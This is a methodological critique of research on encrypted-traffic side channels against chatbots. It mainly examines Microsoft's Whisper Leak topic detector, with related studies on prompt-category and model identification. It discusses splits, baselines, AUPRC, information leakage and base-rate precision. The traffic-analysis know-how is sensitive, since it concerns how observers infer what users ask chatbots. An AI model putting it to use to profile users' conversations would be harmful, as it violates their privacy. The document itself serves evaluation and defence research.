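Recordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If the chatbot answers "Is it a no-no to launder money?" in an unusually chatty style, the classifier may miss most of its 100 recordings, and the hundredth miss adds little to what the first ten showed. Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as pupils in schools, face the same problem. They use a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

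n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of groups (20 phrasings), m is the size of each group (100 recordings), and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. ρ is 0 if knowing one recording's result doesn't help predict another's in the same group, and 1 if, for every phrasing, the classifier catches either all the recordings or none.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 90% recall |
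|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 183 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 20 | 6.7 points |

McDonald and Bar Or do not report the correlation ρ, and their table does not give enough information to calculate it. The recall for each phrasing would be enough to estimate it. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the effective sample size less than a tenth of the apparent one.

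The five trials help somewhat, because each one draws a new set of 20 test phrasings. On average, about 67 of the 100 phrasings end up in at least one test. But the trials reuse the same recordings, and all the phrasings came from a language model asked for variants of one question. Reporting the median also hides unlucky draws, since two of the five trials could score much lower because of awkward phrasings without changing the median.

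The researchers' later test of padding gives a rough idea of how much a score can vary. They collected new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, and LightGBM with both kinds of data scored 97.5% without padding. The same combination scored 91.3% in the main table. Some of the six-point difference may be due to different proportions of target and comparison traces, which would affect the AUPRC, rather than to chance or a change in the service. The difference is still larger than most of those between the classifiers.

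The comparison questions don't have this problem, since each was sent once. But sending 10,000 queries about one subject and single queries about everything else could create a shortcut. Microsoft notes that some services use semantic caching, which reuses earlier work for questions with a similar meaning. The random extra spaces made the text of each query unique but didn't change its meaning. If caching had made a service answer the money-laundering questions faster, the held-out phrasings would have been faster too, and the test would not have exposed the shortcut. But caching would mainly have affected timing, so it is a poor explanation for the near-perfect scores from sizes alone.

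Pouryousef and colleagues used a simple remedy in a related experiment on identifying which of ten language models produced an answer. They removed repeats by keeping only one recording for each pair of model and prompt, and still got 95.7% against a chance level of 10%. A topic experiment with 2,000 differently worded questions, each sent once, would need no more queries than 20 questions sent 100 times, and would be a much better test of how well the classifier handles new questions.

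### What each kind of split tests

A researcher can divide the data by trace, by prompt or by topic, and the choice determines how unfamiliar the test is.

| Unit that stays together | What is new in the test | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | a new recording of a known question | the classifier recognises another answer to the same question |
| Prompt | a question that training did not include | it recognises other ways to ask |
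| Topic or subtopic | a part of the subject that training did not include | it recognises the subject beyond its examples |

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the first kind of split can inflate accuracy. Earlier studies reported up to 98% accuracy in classifying encrypted traffic, but most of them divided the data packet by packet, so packets from one connection could end up in both the training and the test set. The internet's usual transport protocol gives each connection a random starting number and counts up from there. Because packets from one connection carry similar numbers, a classifier can match a test packet to a connection it saw in training and repeat that connection's label. When Zhao and colleagues kept each connection whole, five earlier models, fully retrained to distinguish 120 websites, identified the right one only 28 to 44% of the time.

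Sizes and times from a chatbot contain no such counter, but repeated recordings of one question can cause a similar problem. If the answers to a question are nearly the same each time, a classifier can match the test trace to a training trace without having learned anything about the subject. Splitting by prompt prevents this only to the extent that the prompts differ. McDonald and Bar Or's 100 phrasings about money laundering are mostly rewordings of one question, so splitting their data by prompt is not much stricter than splitting it by trace.

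The prompts used by Pouryousef and colleagues differ more from one another. Their six categories of task have ten prompts each, and two coding prompts can ask for quite different programs. Using only the traffic from the chatbot to the user, their classifier picked the right category 67.4% of the time on held-out prompts, against 16.7% for guessing. (The figure in the abstract is 76.7%, but the results section and its table both have 67.4%.) This is much lower than the scores in *Whisper Leak*, but the split is only one possible cause. The task also has six classes, and the study uses a different measure and much cruder features.

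The benchmark also provides only weak evidence when the prompts differ. The classifier found 80% of the summarising tasks and only 53% of the coding tasks, but each figure is based on just ten prompts, repeated 100 times on each of ten models, so two or three unusual coding prompts could account for much of the gap.

No one has yet tried a split by topic on the money-laundering detector. The researchers could train it on questions about whether money laundering is illegal and test it on questions about how banks must report it, or how a company can check a new customer. Some whole subjects among the comparison questions also need to be reserved for the test, because an observer will meet subjects that were missing from the training data. The closest trial so far is one that Bar Or described on the podcast, without giving counts. He asked a chatbot about money and about laundering machines,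 and the classifier did not flag the answers. It did flag money laundering, but he recalled that some ways of asking about it produced a probability not very close to 1.

The paper is unclear about which comparison traces were used in the test. It says the researchers divided "all negative control samples", meaning the comparison traces, between training and validation. That would leave none for the test, but the AUPRC cannot be calculated without them. If the test reused comparison traces from training, the classifier could have memorised them, which would make its false positive rate look lower than it was.

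Judging by the scores, this probably did not happen. A classifier that has learned nothing gets an AUPRC close to the share of target traces in its test. If the researchers held out a fifth of the comparison questions, as they did with the target phrasings, each test had about 2,343 comparison traces and 2,000 target traces, a target share of 46%. The four lowest scores in the table, all from DistilBERT, are between 46.2% and 46.6%. If the test had used all 11,716 comparison traces, failed classifiers would have scored around 15%. If it had used only the validation traces, the share would have been about 77%, and dozens of the printed scores would be worse than guessing. A held-out fifth is therefore the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from four scores. The paper's appendix points to a public repository with the training and benchmarking code, where the lines that divide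 the data would show which split was used.

### More data, and more random answers

Collecting the traffic for one model took about a week on a rented machine, according to McDonald. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, the researchers gathered a larger set of 121,111 traces to test whether more training data would improve the attack. The AUPRC of all three classifiers rose with the amount of data, and with the most data, DistilBERT scored well above the other two. The researchers conclude that an observer with more data could do substantially better than their main results.

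The make-up of the larger dataset narrows that conclusion. It has 9.4 comparison traces for every target trace, which works out at about 11,600 target traces and 109,500 comparison traces. The main experiment had up to 10,000 target traces and 11,716 comparison traces. The researchers therefore collected nine times as many comparison questions but only about 16% more target traces, all from the same 100 phrasings. The rising curves are good evidence that a classifier improves with more training data of this mix. They provide little evidence about whether it would recognise a wider range of questions about money laundering, which the extra data did not contain. The curves also cannot be compared with the 90.1% for GPT-4o in the main table, because the AUPRC depends on the proportion of target traces.

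In the other experiment, McDonald and Bar Or varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the chatbot picks its tokens. They tested GPT-4o at 21 settings from 0 to 1, with five trials at each. The classifier was LightGBM according to the text, but the LSTM according to the graph's caption. Scores seemed slightly lower at high temperatures. Comparing the settings up to 0.5 with those from 0.6 gave a p-value of 0.0986, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 10% of the time if temperature had no effect. This is not significant by the usual 5% standard, but temperature may still have an effect too small for this experiment to establish. The researchers call for more trials.

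Temperature makes a much bigger difference when the task is to recognise a known prompt. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, whose abstract Schneier quotes in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, tried to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, under four speculative-decoding schemes. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 24% for the EAGLE scheme and from 95.2% to 63.6% for BiLD, but barely changed for REST (100% to 99.6%).

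The two results are compatible. To recognise one prompt among 50, a classifier needs the new answer to resemble earlier answers to that prompt, and a high temperature makes them diverge. A topic detector needs only the features that answers on a subject share, such as recurring terms and a typical layout, and these can remain after a good deal of rewording. Splitting the data by trace and keeping the temperature low therefore both favour the observer, because together they make the test answers close copies of the training answers. McDonald and Bar Or did neither in their main experiment.

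### Whether the scores are a lower bound

McDonald and Bar Or describe their results as a "lower bound" on what an attacker could do, and Microsoft's announcement calls them a baseline risk level that could grow. They argue that a real attacker could collect more data, build better classifiers, observe long conversations, and combine evidence from several conversations by the same person. They also concede that the variety of real traffic and the noise on real networks might reduce performance.

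This claim is nearly right for their own dataset. Someone with the same recordings could use the same classifiers, and a better method could only improve on them. For Llama 4 Scout, for example, testing only the LSTM would have given a score of 70%, when 97.6% was possible. The claim is also supported by the evidence that more data helps and by the poor design of the validation set, which probably lowered the classifiers' accuracy somewhat. The main correction is for the selection among nine configurations, and it is likely to be small for the highest-scoring models.

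The claim is much weaker as a prediction about surveillance. A lower bound has to hold under conditions less favourable than those of the experiment, and most of the conditions here favour the observer. The test phrasings closely resemble the training phrasings, the comparison questions are mostly easy to reject, and the observer trains on the same service that the test uses. Because these advantages come from the test itself, an observer with ten times the traffic and better classifiers could still do worse on real conversations about money laundering than the classifiers did on the 20 held-out phrasings.

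The published figure is the result of the median trial for the best configuration. A more cautious estimate would use the lower end of the range consistent with the data, which could be wide with 20 test phrasings per trial. The repeated recordings do not bias the published figure, but they make it look more precise than it is.

Two of the four arguments for the lower bound also concern situations that nobody tested. Several conversations by the same person would strengthen the evidence if the classifier's errors were independent across conversations, but they may not be, because people have habits. A law student whose ordinary questions resemble the target topic would repeatedly trigger false alarms, and an observer who combined them would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

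## Baselines: what a score must beat

A topic classifier's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, the score that a simpler procedure gets on the same test. Random guessing is right 50% of the time when there are two equally common answers, but only 2% of the time when there are fifty. In the 50-prompt experiment that Schneier quotes, the weakest result at the highest temperature was 24%, twelve times what guessing achieves. Four baselines are useful for judging a topic classifier: random guessing, always choosing the largest class, a classifier that receives only one trivial feature, and a classifier that reads the unencrypted text.

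### What a gap from each baseline shows

With n equally common classes, random guessing is right 1/n of the time. If the test is fair, a score clearly above that level shows that the traces carry some information about the label. A score near chance is much weaker evidence that they carry none. For example, Carlini and Nasr could at first tell two prompts to Claude 3 Opus apart only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then noticed that the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. When they estimated the number of tokens from each packet's size and corrected the times, they reached 100% on the same task.

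When the classes differ in size, always choosing the largest one is a better baseline than guessing. McDonald and Bar Or's larger dataset has 9.4 comparison traces for every target trace, so a program that never flags anything is 90.4% accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, so studies that report balanced accuracy have already accounted for the difference in class size.

The third baseline is a classifier trained in the usual way but on a single simple feature, such as the number of packets in the answer. If packet count alone gives almost the same score as the full classifier, the topic leaks mostly through answer length. The gap between the two scores is how much the rest of the trace adds.

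The fourth is an upper reference. The researchers have the text of every answer, so they can train a classifier on it to see how well the topic can be identified without encryption. This shows whether a low score on encrypted traffic is because the traffic hides the topic or because the label is hard to recover even from the text. For example, one of the logical reasoning prompts used by Pouryousef and colleagues asks how many socks someone must pull from a drawer to get a matching pair, and a reader could reasonably label the answer as mathematics.

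McDonald and Bar Or report neither a length-only baseline nor a plaintext reference. The plaintext reference for their task would probably be close to 100%, since a search for "launder" would find nearly all the target answers and few others. Results from Zhang and colleagues can partly substitute for this reference. Their classifier identified the disease in 92.0% of conversations with a chatbot built on GPT, but only 73.0% with the GPT-4o API. If the same model wrote both sets of answers, someone reading the API's text could presumably identify the disease in at least 92% of conversations, and the 19-point gap is due to the API's coarser packets.

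### The chance level of the AUPRC

The chance level for the AUPRC is π, the share of target traces in the test set. At any threshold, a classifier that scores traces at random flags the same fraction of target traces as of comparison traces, so the flagged traces have the same mix as the whole test set. Precision therefore equals π at every level of recall, and the area under this flat precision-recall curve is also π. *Ratio law* (2024) derives the same result with an integral.

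It also follows from a general formula that McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, F(t) is the share of all traces that score above t, and E averages over thresholds set at the target traces' scores. If scores are random, FPR(t) equals F(t), so their ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to π.

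McDonald and Bar Or give chance as 50%, which would be correct if the test had equal numbers of target and comparison traces. If they held out a fifth of the comparison questions, which would fit the weakest scores in their table, chance was about 46%, a figure calculated here and not taken from the paper. They may have balanced the classes by resampling, since they say in the caption to a later result that they did not do so there. But then their four lowest medians would all be about four points below chance.

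The difference matters little for a score of 98% but more for a weak one, such as the 53.1% that DistilBERT reached on Mistral Large from timing alone. That score is 3 or 7 points above chance, depending on the baseline.

A larger problem is that a good classifier's AUPRC also depends on π. If a detector flags target traces at 50 times the rate it flags comparison traces at every threshold, its AUPRC is 98% when half the test traces are on the target topic. When the share is 9.6%, as in the larger dataset, the same detector's AUPRC is 84%.

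The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it (AUROC) avoids this problem. Its chance level is always 50%, and the detector in the example scores 99% with either mix. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends the AUROC for that reason. However, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that readers can easily misjudge a classifier from its ROC curve when negative cases far outnumber positive ones.

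McDermott and colleagues argue that imbalance is the wrong reason to choose either measure. The AUROC weights every ranking mistake equally, while the AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. An observer who can follow up only a few flags cares most about those scores, which is a good reason for McDonald and Bar Or to use the AUPRC. They also call their dataset highly imbalanced, but the two classes in their main dataset are similar in size. Any study that reports an AUPRC should also report π.

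### Recognising six kinds of task

Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment on prompt categories is the best available example of a trivial-feature baseline. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories: summarising, writing code, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation, and adversarial requests (attempts to make a model misbehave). They ran ten open models, of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, on their own server and sent each prompt to each model in 100 separate sessions, producing 60,000 traces.

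They trained a separate random forest for each model, so that differences between models could not reveal the category. They tested each forest on held-out prompts, 12 at a time, then averaged the accuracy within each model and across the ten models.

| Traffic the classifier received | Features | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0 | 16.67% |
| Request only | 16 | 51.68% |
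| Response only | 22 | 67.37% |
| Request and response | 168 | 65.10% |

A classifier that uses only the request scores 51.68%, although every prompt fits in a single packet and none of the test prompts appeared in training. This works because the categories differ in prompt length. A prompt that asks for a summary has to include the text to be summarised, so the median encrypted request in that category is 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other five categories are between 77.5 and 283 bytes. A classifier that recognised only the summarising prompts and guessed among the other five categories would score 33.3%.

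Real observers can also see the size of a request, so request size is a leak as well as a shortcut. But it is unreliable because the sizes reflect how the researchers wrote their 60 prompts. Someone who pastes in 300 lines of faulty code also sends a long request, which this classifier might mistake for a summarising task. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore treat the response-only score as their main result.

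Using the request as well as the response lowers accuracy from 67.37% to 65.10%, even though it adds information. With only 48 training prompts, the size of a request nearly identifies the prompt, so a random forest can learn sizes that do not carry over to new prompts. But the gap is small, and the two scores also come from very different numbers of features.

The standard deviation across models is 11.24 points for the response-only scores and 0.81 for the request-only scores, which vary less because every model received the same prompts. Neither figure measures how much the result would change with 60 new prompts. In the worst case, where the classifier is always right about some prompts and always wrong about the rest, the standard error would be about 6 points, and 67% would still be far above chance.

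The researchers also divided the response features into families. They trained a classifier on each family alone, and another on everything except that family.

| Response features | Number | Accuracy alone | Points lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 8 | 55.40% | 7.26 |
| Packet size | 7 | 49.11% | 8.34 |
| Rate | 2 | 42.23% | 0.01 |
| Volume | 2 | 37.12% | 0.05 |
| Order of packets | 3 | 36.63% | 1.74 |

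Volume is the nearest thing here to an answer-length baseline. It raises accuracy from 17% to 37%, and the full set of response features adds another 30 points, so the classifier is using more than answer length. Removing volume lowers accuracy by only 0.05 points because the packet-size and timing features convey much the same information.

The classifier most often confused code and mathematics, mistaking 16% of coding traces for mathematics and 15% of mathematics traces for code. Of all 15 pairs of categories, these two had the most similar response features, mainly because their packets arrived at a similar pace. Their answers differed substantially in length and duration, so length evidently did not separate them reliably on new prompts. If the category numbers in the results follow the order of the paper's list, the next most common error was mistaking technical explanations for adversarial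 requests, at 12%.

No experiment in the body of the paper produced the 76.7% given in the abstract. Other figures in the abstract don't match the body either. Accuracy in recognising the model is 97.7% in the abstract but 95.67% in the main experiment. For recognising what a team of AI agents is working on, it is "up to 90.7%" in the abstract but 86.0% in the results. The abstract also gives 2,838 runs by such teams, while the methods section reports 3,970 retained runs. The abstract probably describes an earlier version of the data. The figure to use is 67.37%, because the paper explains how it was obtained.

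### Other shortcuts and the controls for them

Request length is easy to exclude, because it is in a separate packet. Other shortcuts are in the response itself.

| Possible shortcut | How it could predict the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | the chatbot declines many questions in one class with a stock sentence | mark refusals in the plaintext and score them separately |
| Content filters | a filter blocks questions in one class more often | report failed queries by class and subject |
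| Answer length | answers in one class are longer or more uniform | train a classifier on length alone, and cut all traces to the same length |
| Formatting | answers in one class contain more lists or code blocks | ask for plain paragraphs in both classes |
| Time of collection | the service was slower, or its software different, while one class was being recorded | shuffle the queries, and test whether a classifier can recognise the recording date |

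Refusals could affect the results of the experiment on kinds of task, because some models presumably declined some of the adversarial requests. A classifier that recognises short refusals is detecting the model's reaction, so it would miss adversarial requests that the model complied with. Refusals might still be useful to an observer, because if a chatbot answers every question about a banned protest with the same sentence, its refusals are a strong signal of the topic.

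In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or report that providers' content filters made some comparison queries fail, so some models have slightly fewer than 11,716 comparison traces. Such filters mostly block questions about subjects like crime, sex and violence, so the lost questions may have been closer in topic to money laundering than the average Quora question. A random sample contained few such questions to begin with. The effect on the AUPRC is probably tiny, which a list of the failed questions would confirm or refute.

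Carlini and Nasr capped the length of answers through the API but could not do so on the ChatGPT website. For the website, they used only the first 400 packets of each recording and discarded any recording with fewer. This removes length as a clue, but the website results therefore apply only to long answers.

McDonald and Bar Or did not test length alone, but their timing results put a rough limit on how much it could reveal. The timing-only inputs also contained the number of packets in the answer, because the sequences were padded with zeros. For Mistral Large, the best timing-only classifier scored 64.3%, while the LSTM scored 100.0% from packet sizes. If the number of packets had been enough to identify the topic, the timing-only classifiers should have scored higher, unless they made poor use of it. The near-perfect scores for the most exposed models are therefore unlikely to come mainly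 from answer length.

The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a similar check. In the GPT-4o API, 98% of packets held two tokens, so the sequence of token counts reveals little except its length. A classifier given only these counts had the correct disease among its top three choices 26.4% of the time, close to the 30% expected from guessing. Answer length apparently did not identify the disease. The low scores also suggest that labels did not leak from training into the test, since a leak would probably have raised these scores too.

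Formatting is harder to classify as a shortcut or a leak. Legal answers may often contain bulleted lists of penalties, and if real users get such lists too, an observer can use that formatting to identify the topic. Repeating the queries with a request for plain paragraphs would show how much of the score depends on formatting.

Time of collection, by contrast, has nothing to do with the topic, but its effect could be large because the timing of a service's responses changes. When Carlini and Nasr trained a classifier on GPT-3.5 traffic from one day, its accuracy fell to chance after about a month. Had they recorded one class in the first week and the other in the fifth, a classifier could have separated them by date. Microsoft's researchers shuffled their queries to prevent this. Pouryousef and colleagues do not say in what order they sent theirs, and timing features were their most informative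 group. Their public data include a trial number for each recording, so anyone can test whether early and late repetitions of the same prompt differ.

The same benchmark may contain another kind of shortcut. In the model-recognition experiment, the size of the smallest burst in a response was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that this could come from records that the serving software adds, such as metadata. If so, the classifier is partly detecting differences in software instead of the models' behaviour. The category experiment avoids this problem because each model has its own classifier.

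### Measuring the leak in bits

Accuracy measures only how often the classifier's first choice is right. Suppose ten diseases are equally common. One classifier always correctly narrows them down to two, then guesses between them. Another also picks the right disease half the time, but its errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but an insurer would learn much more about a person's health from the first.

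Information theory captures the difference. The uncertainty about which of ten equally likely diseases someone has is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the label M:

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

H(M) is the uncertainty before the observation, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty that remains after it. The classifier that narrows the choice to two diseases leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it conveys 2.32 bits, compared with 0.74 bits for the other classifier.

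Li, Guo and Hopper (2017) showed in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* that, for n equally likely classes and accuracy α, the information conveyed by a classifier's guesses can vary by (1 − α) log₂(n − 1) bits. With 100 websites and an accuracy of 5%, it can be between 0.06 and 6.36 bits. For the six kinds of task at 67.4%, the same calculation gives between 0.92 and 1.67 of a possible 2.58 bits, if accuracy is about equal across categories.

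The extreme range at low accuracy applies only to poor classifiers. *DeepSE-WF* (2022), a later study of website attacks, relates mutual information to the error of the best possible classifier and finds a much closer connection. If even the best classifier is right only 5% of the time, about 20 of the 100 websites typically remain equally plausible, so the leak cannot exceed log₂(100/20), or 2.32 bits. In practice nobody knows whether a given classifier is the best possible one, so a low score alone does not show that little leaks.

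Fano's inequality connects bits to accuracy in the other direction. If Pₑ is the probability of error and h is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right, then

H(M | X) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(n − 1)

The more uncertainty remains after the observation, the higher the minimum error for any classifier. *Convolutional-Neural-Networks for Deanonymisation of I2P Traffic* (2026) sets h to its maximum value of 1, which makes the bound easier to solve but gives no limit on the error when less than 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

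Pouryousef and colleagues applied this analysis to identifying which of their ten models had produced a response, not to prompt categories. The limits in the table come from solving Fano's inequality with the leakage they report.

| Response features | Estimated leakage | Limit on accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per burst | 3.02 bits | 97% | 86.9% |
| Time between packets | 1.68 bits | 74% | 59.4% |
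| Rate | 1.25 bits | 64% | 31.7% |

For the rate features, the limit is twice the measured accuracy. The researchers attribute such gaps to a loose bound and to errors in estimating leakage from limited data, so the table does not show that a better classifier could reach 64%.

They also argue that leakage is a property of the traffic, not of any particular classifier. This is true of the actual mutual information, but they have only an estimate of it, which depends on a statistical model much as accuracy depends on a classifier. Their statistical model treats the selected features as independent of one another once the language model is known. Features of the same trace usually contain overlapping information, and counting shared evidence more than once can make the language models look easier to separate than they are.

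Estimates can also be far too low. Li and colleagues tried a popular nearest-neighbour method on 100 websites and estimated that about 2 bits leaked. By Fano's inequality, that would limit any classifier to 45% accuracy, but published attacks had already passed 90%. The team switched to a method based on estimated probability densities and found unusually high leakage from a defence called WTF-PAD. Other researchers then identified websites with 90% accuracy despite that defence.

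The leakage and the limit also apply only to the chosen features. A trace with hundreds of packets has too many dimensions for a direct estimate, so researchers summarise it first. A classifier given the whole sequence may use information that the summary lost.

### Why the headline percentages cannot be ranked

An AUPRC of 98%, a ten-way accuracy of 90% and a six-way accuracy of 67% cannot be used to rank the attacks by strength, because the tests have too little in common.

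| | McDonald and Bar Or | Zhang and colleagues | Pouryousef and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | money laundering or not | one of ten diseases or clause types | one of six kinds of task |
| Score | AUPRC above 98% for the most exposed models | accuracy of about 90% | mean accuracy of 67% |
| Chance level | about 46% | about 10% | 16.7% |
| Test prompts | rewordings of one question | new cases in a fixed format | different tasks |
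| Services | commercial APIs | commercial services and the researchers' own vLLM servers | the researchers' own server |
| Score with chance set to 0% | 96% | 89% | 61% |

The last row rescales each score so that guessing gets 0% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. This removes the difference in baselines, but AUPRC still measures how well a classifier ranks traces, while accuracy measures how often it picks the right label.

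The number of possible answers also affects how good a score looks. Suppose someone uses the ten-way classifier only to decide whether a conversation is about one particular disease. Among 1,000 conversations, 100 for each disease, it would miss about 10 of the 100 on that disease and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 900. The same classifier would then have an accuracy of 98% on this yes-or-no question.

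The six-way classifier benefits in the same way. Based on the precision and recall that Pouryousef and colleagues report for summarising tasks, it would be about 92% accurate at deciding whether a task is a summary. For coding, it would be 86% accurate, only about three points above the 83% from always answering "no".

Even within one study, which attribute appears to leak more can depend on the measure. On the ChatGPT website with GPT-4, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy, and identified which of ten languages a story was in with 49% accuracy. The topic therefore leaks more than the language by accuracy, and still does after rescaling for chance, at 58% against 43%. Measured in bits, the language leaks more. The language guesses convey at least 0.7 bits, while the topic guesses convey about 0.26 if both kinds of question are equally easy to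 recognise, because there are ten possible languages and only two possible topics.

To compare two attacks, researchers need to run both on the same traces, with the same split and measure. This is now practical because Microsoft has published its classifiers, and Pouryousef and colleagues have published their traffic. Training the *Whisper Leak* classifiers on the six kinds of task would show how much of the gap between 98% and 67% comes from the simpler features and the random forest, and how much comes from the harder question.

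## Rare topics: how many alarms would be true

In the main *Whisper Leak* experiment, nearly half of the test traces were probably about money laundering. On a real network that share would be far smaller, so a false positive rate that looks negligible in the laboratory could produce many more false alarms than true ones. The ratio of false to true alarms depends on the detector's recall, its false positive rate and how rare the topic is.

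### Precision at different base rates

Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate, and N the number of comparison conversations for each conversation on the target topic. For each target conversation, the detector raises r true flags on average and N × f false ones. Precision is the true flags as a share of all flags:

precision = r / (r + N f)

Take a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and suppose it monitors a network that carries 100 target conversations.

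| Comparison conversations per target conversation | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Almost every flag is true when on-topic and off-topic conversations are equally common, but only about one flag in 112 is true when off-topic conversations outnumber on-topic ones 10,000 to 1.

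When the topic is rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. With 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would lift it to 47%. An observer looking for a rare topic will therefore set a very strict threshold and accept that the detector misses most target conversations.

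A flag can be useful even when precision is low. It multiplies the odds that a conversation is on the target topic by r/f, which is 90 for this detector. The odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to 90 in 10,000, so an observer who has another way to investigate people could use the flags as a shortlist.

### The same argument in two older fields

People tend to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a positive result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to software that watches computers for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

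Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are true. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are true. A later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false.

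Researchers faced the same difficulty with website fingerprinting, which means identifying the page someone is visiting from encrypted traffic. Much of their work concerns Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* distinguishes closed-world tests, in which the classifier is tested only on pages it was trained on, from open-world tests, which also include unfamiliar pages. A closed world would be realistic only if people used Tor just to visit a short list of censored pages.

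Wang, in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, uses the precision formula above with an extra term for confusing one monitored page with another. Wang criticizes earlier papers for calculating precision directly from the counts in their test sets, which amounts to assuming that real users visit sensitive pages as often as the experimenters did, about half the time in many studies. With 1,000 ordinary visits for each sensitive one, the best earlier attack had a precision of 14%. Wang raised this to at least 86% by adding methods for rejecting doubtful classifications. So a low base rate does not rule out a precise attack. Wang could support this claim because the dataset had 80,000 ordinary pages.

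The ratio of ordinary to monitored visits still needs checking in newer work. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) tests attacks against the traffic of real Tor users and reports 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall, with ten ordinary visits for each monitored one (a base rate of 9%). If every wrong alarm came from an ordinary visit, the false positive rate was about 0.42%, and the same threshold would give a precision of about 2% at 10,000 ordinary visits for each monitored one.

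Few published chatbot results can go into the formula. Pouryousef and colleagues tested only in a closed world, as did Zhang and colleagues, so neither study has a false positive rate for unfamiliar conversations. McDonald and Bar Or have one and used it to project precision for a rare topic.

### Whisper Leak's projection for 10,000 to 1

McDonald and Bar Or estimated each detector's precision with 10,000 comparison conversations for every target conversation, at four levels of recall. They report 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall for 17 of the 28 chatbot models. Precision stays at 100% at 50% recall for eight of the 17, and it reaches 100% only at 5% recall for another three models. These rows show the range.

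| Chatbot model and host | 5% recall | 10% recall | 20% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo (Alibaba) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 100.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

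None of the 112 entries in the full table lies between 10.5% and 100%. Precision normally changes gradually as the threshold loosens, so this wide gap is probably due to a small test set. The paper doesn't give the number of false positives behind each entry, so the calculation below uses the printed figures.

The earlier analysis of how the researchers divided their data suggested that each test had about 2,343 comparison traces. In a test of that size, the lowest false positive rate above zero is 1/2,343, or 0.043%. With 10,000 other conversations for each target conversation, that rate produces about 4.3 false alarms per target conversation, whether or not the detector catches the target. Because the measured false positive rate can change only in steps of 1/2,343, the formula can give only certain values for the share of alarms that are true.

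| False positives among 2,343 comparison traces | 5% recall | 10% recall | 20% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

In the published table, 10.5% appears four times at 50% recall and 2.3% appears four times at 10% recall, which are the values a single false positive would give. Qwen2.5 Turbo's 3.8% matches three false positives, and the 2.8% for two other models matches four. So "100%" appears to mean that the researchers saw no false positives at that threshold. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, one Quora question would account for the whole drop from 100% to 10.5%.

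The table is further evidence that the test used about a fifth of the comparison questions. If it had used all 11,716 comparison traces, five false positives would also give 10.5%, but one to four would give values from 37% down to 13%, and it would be odd for none of these to appear in the table.

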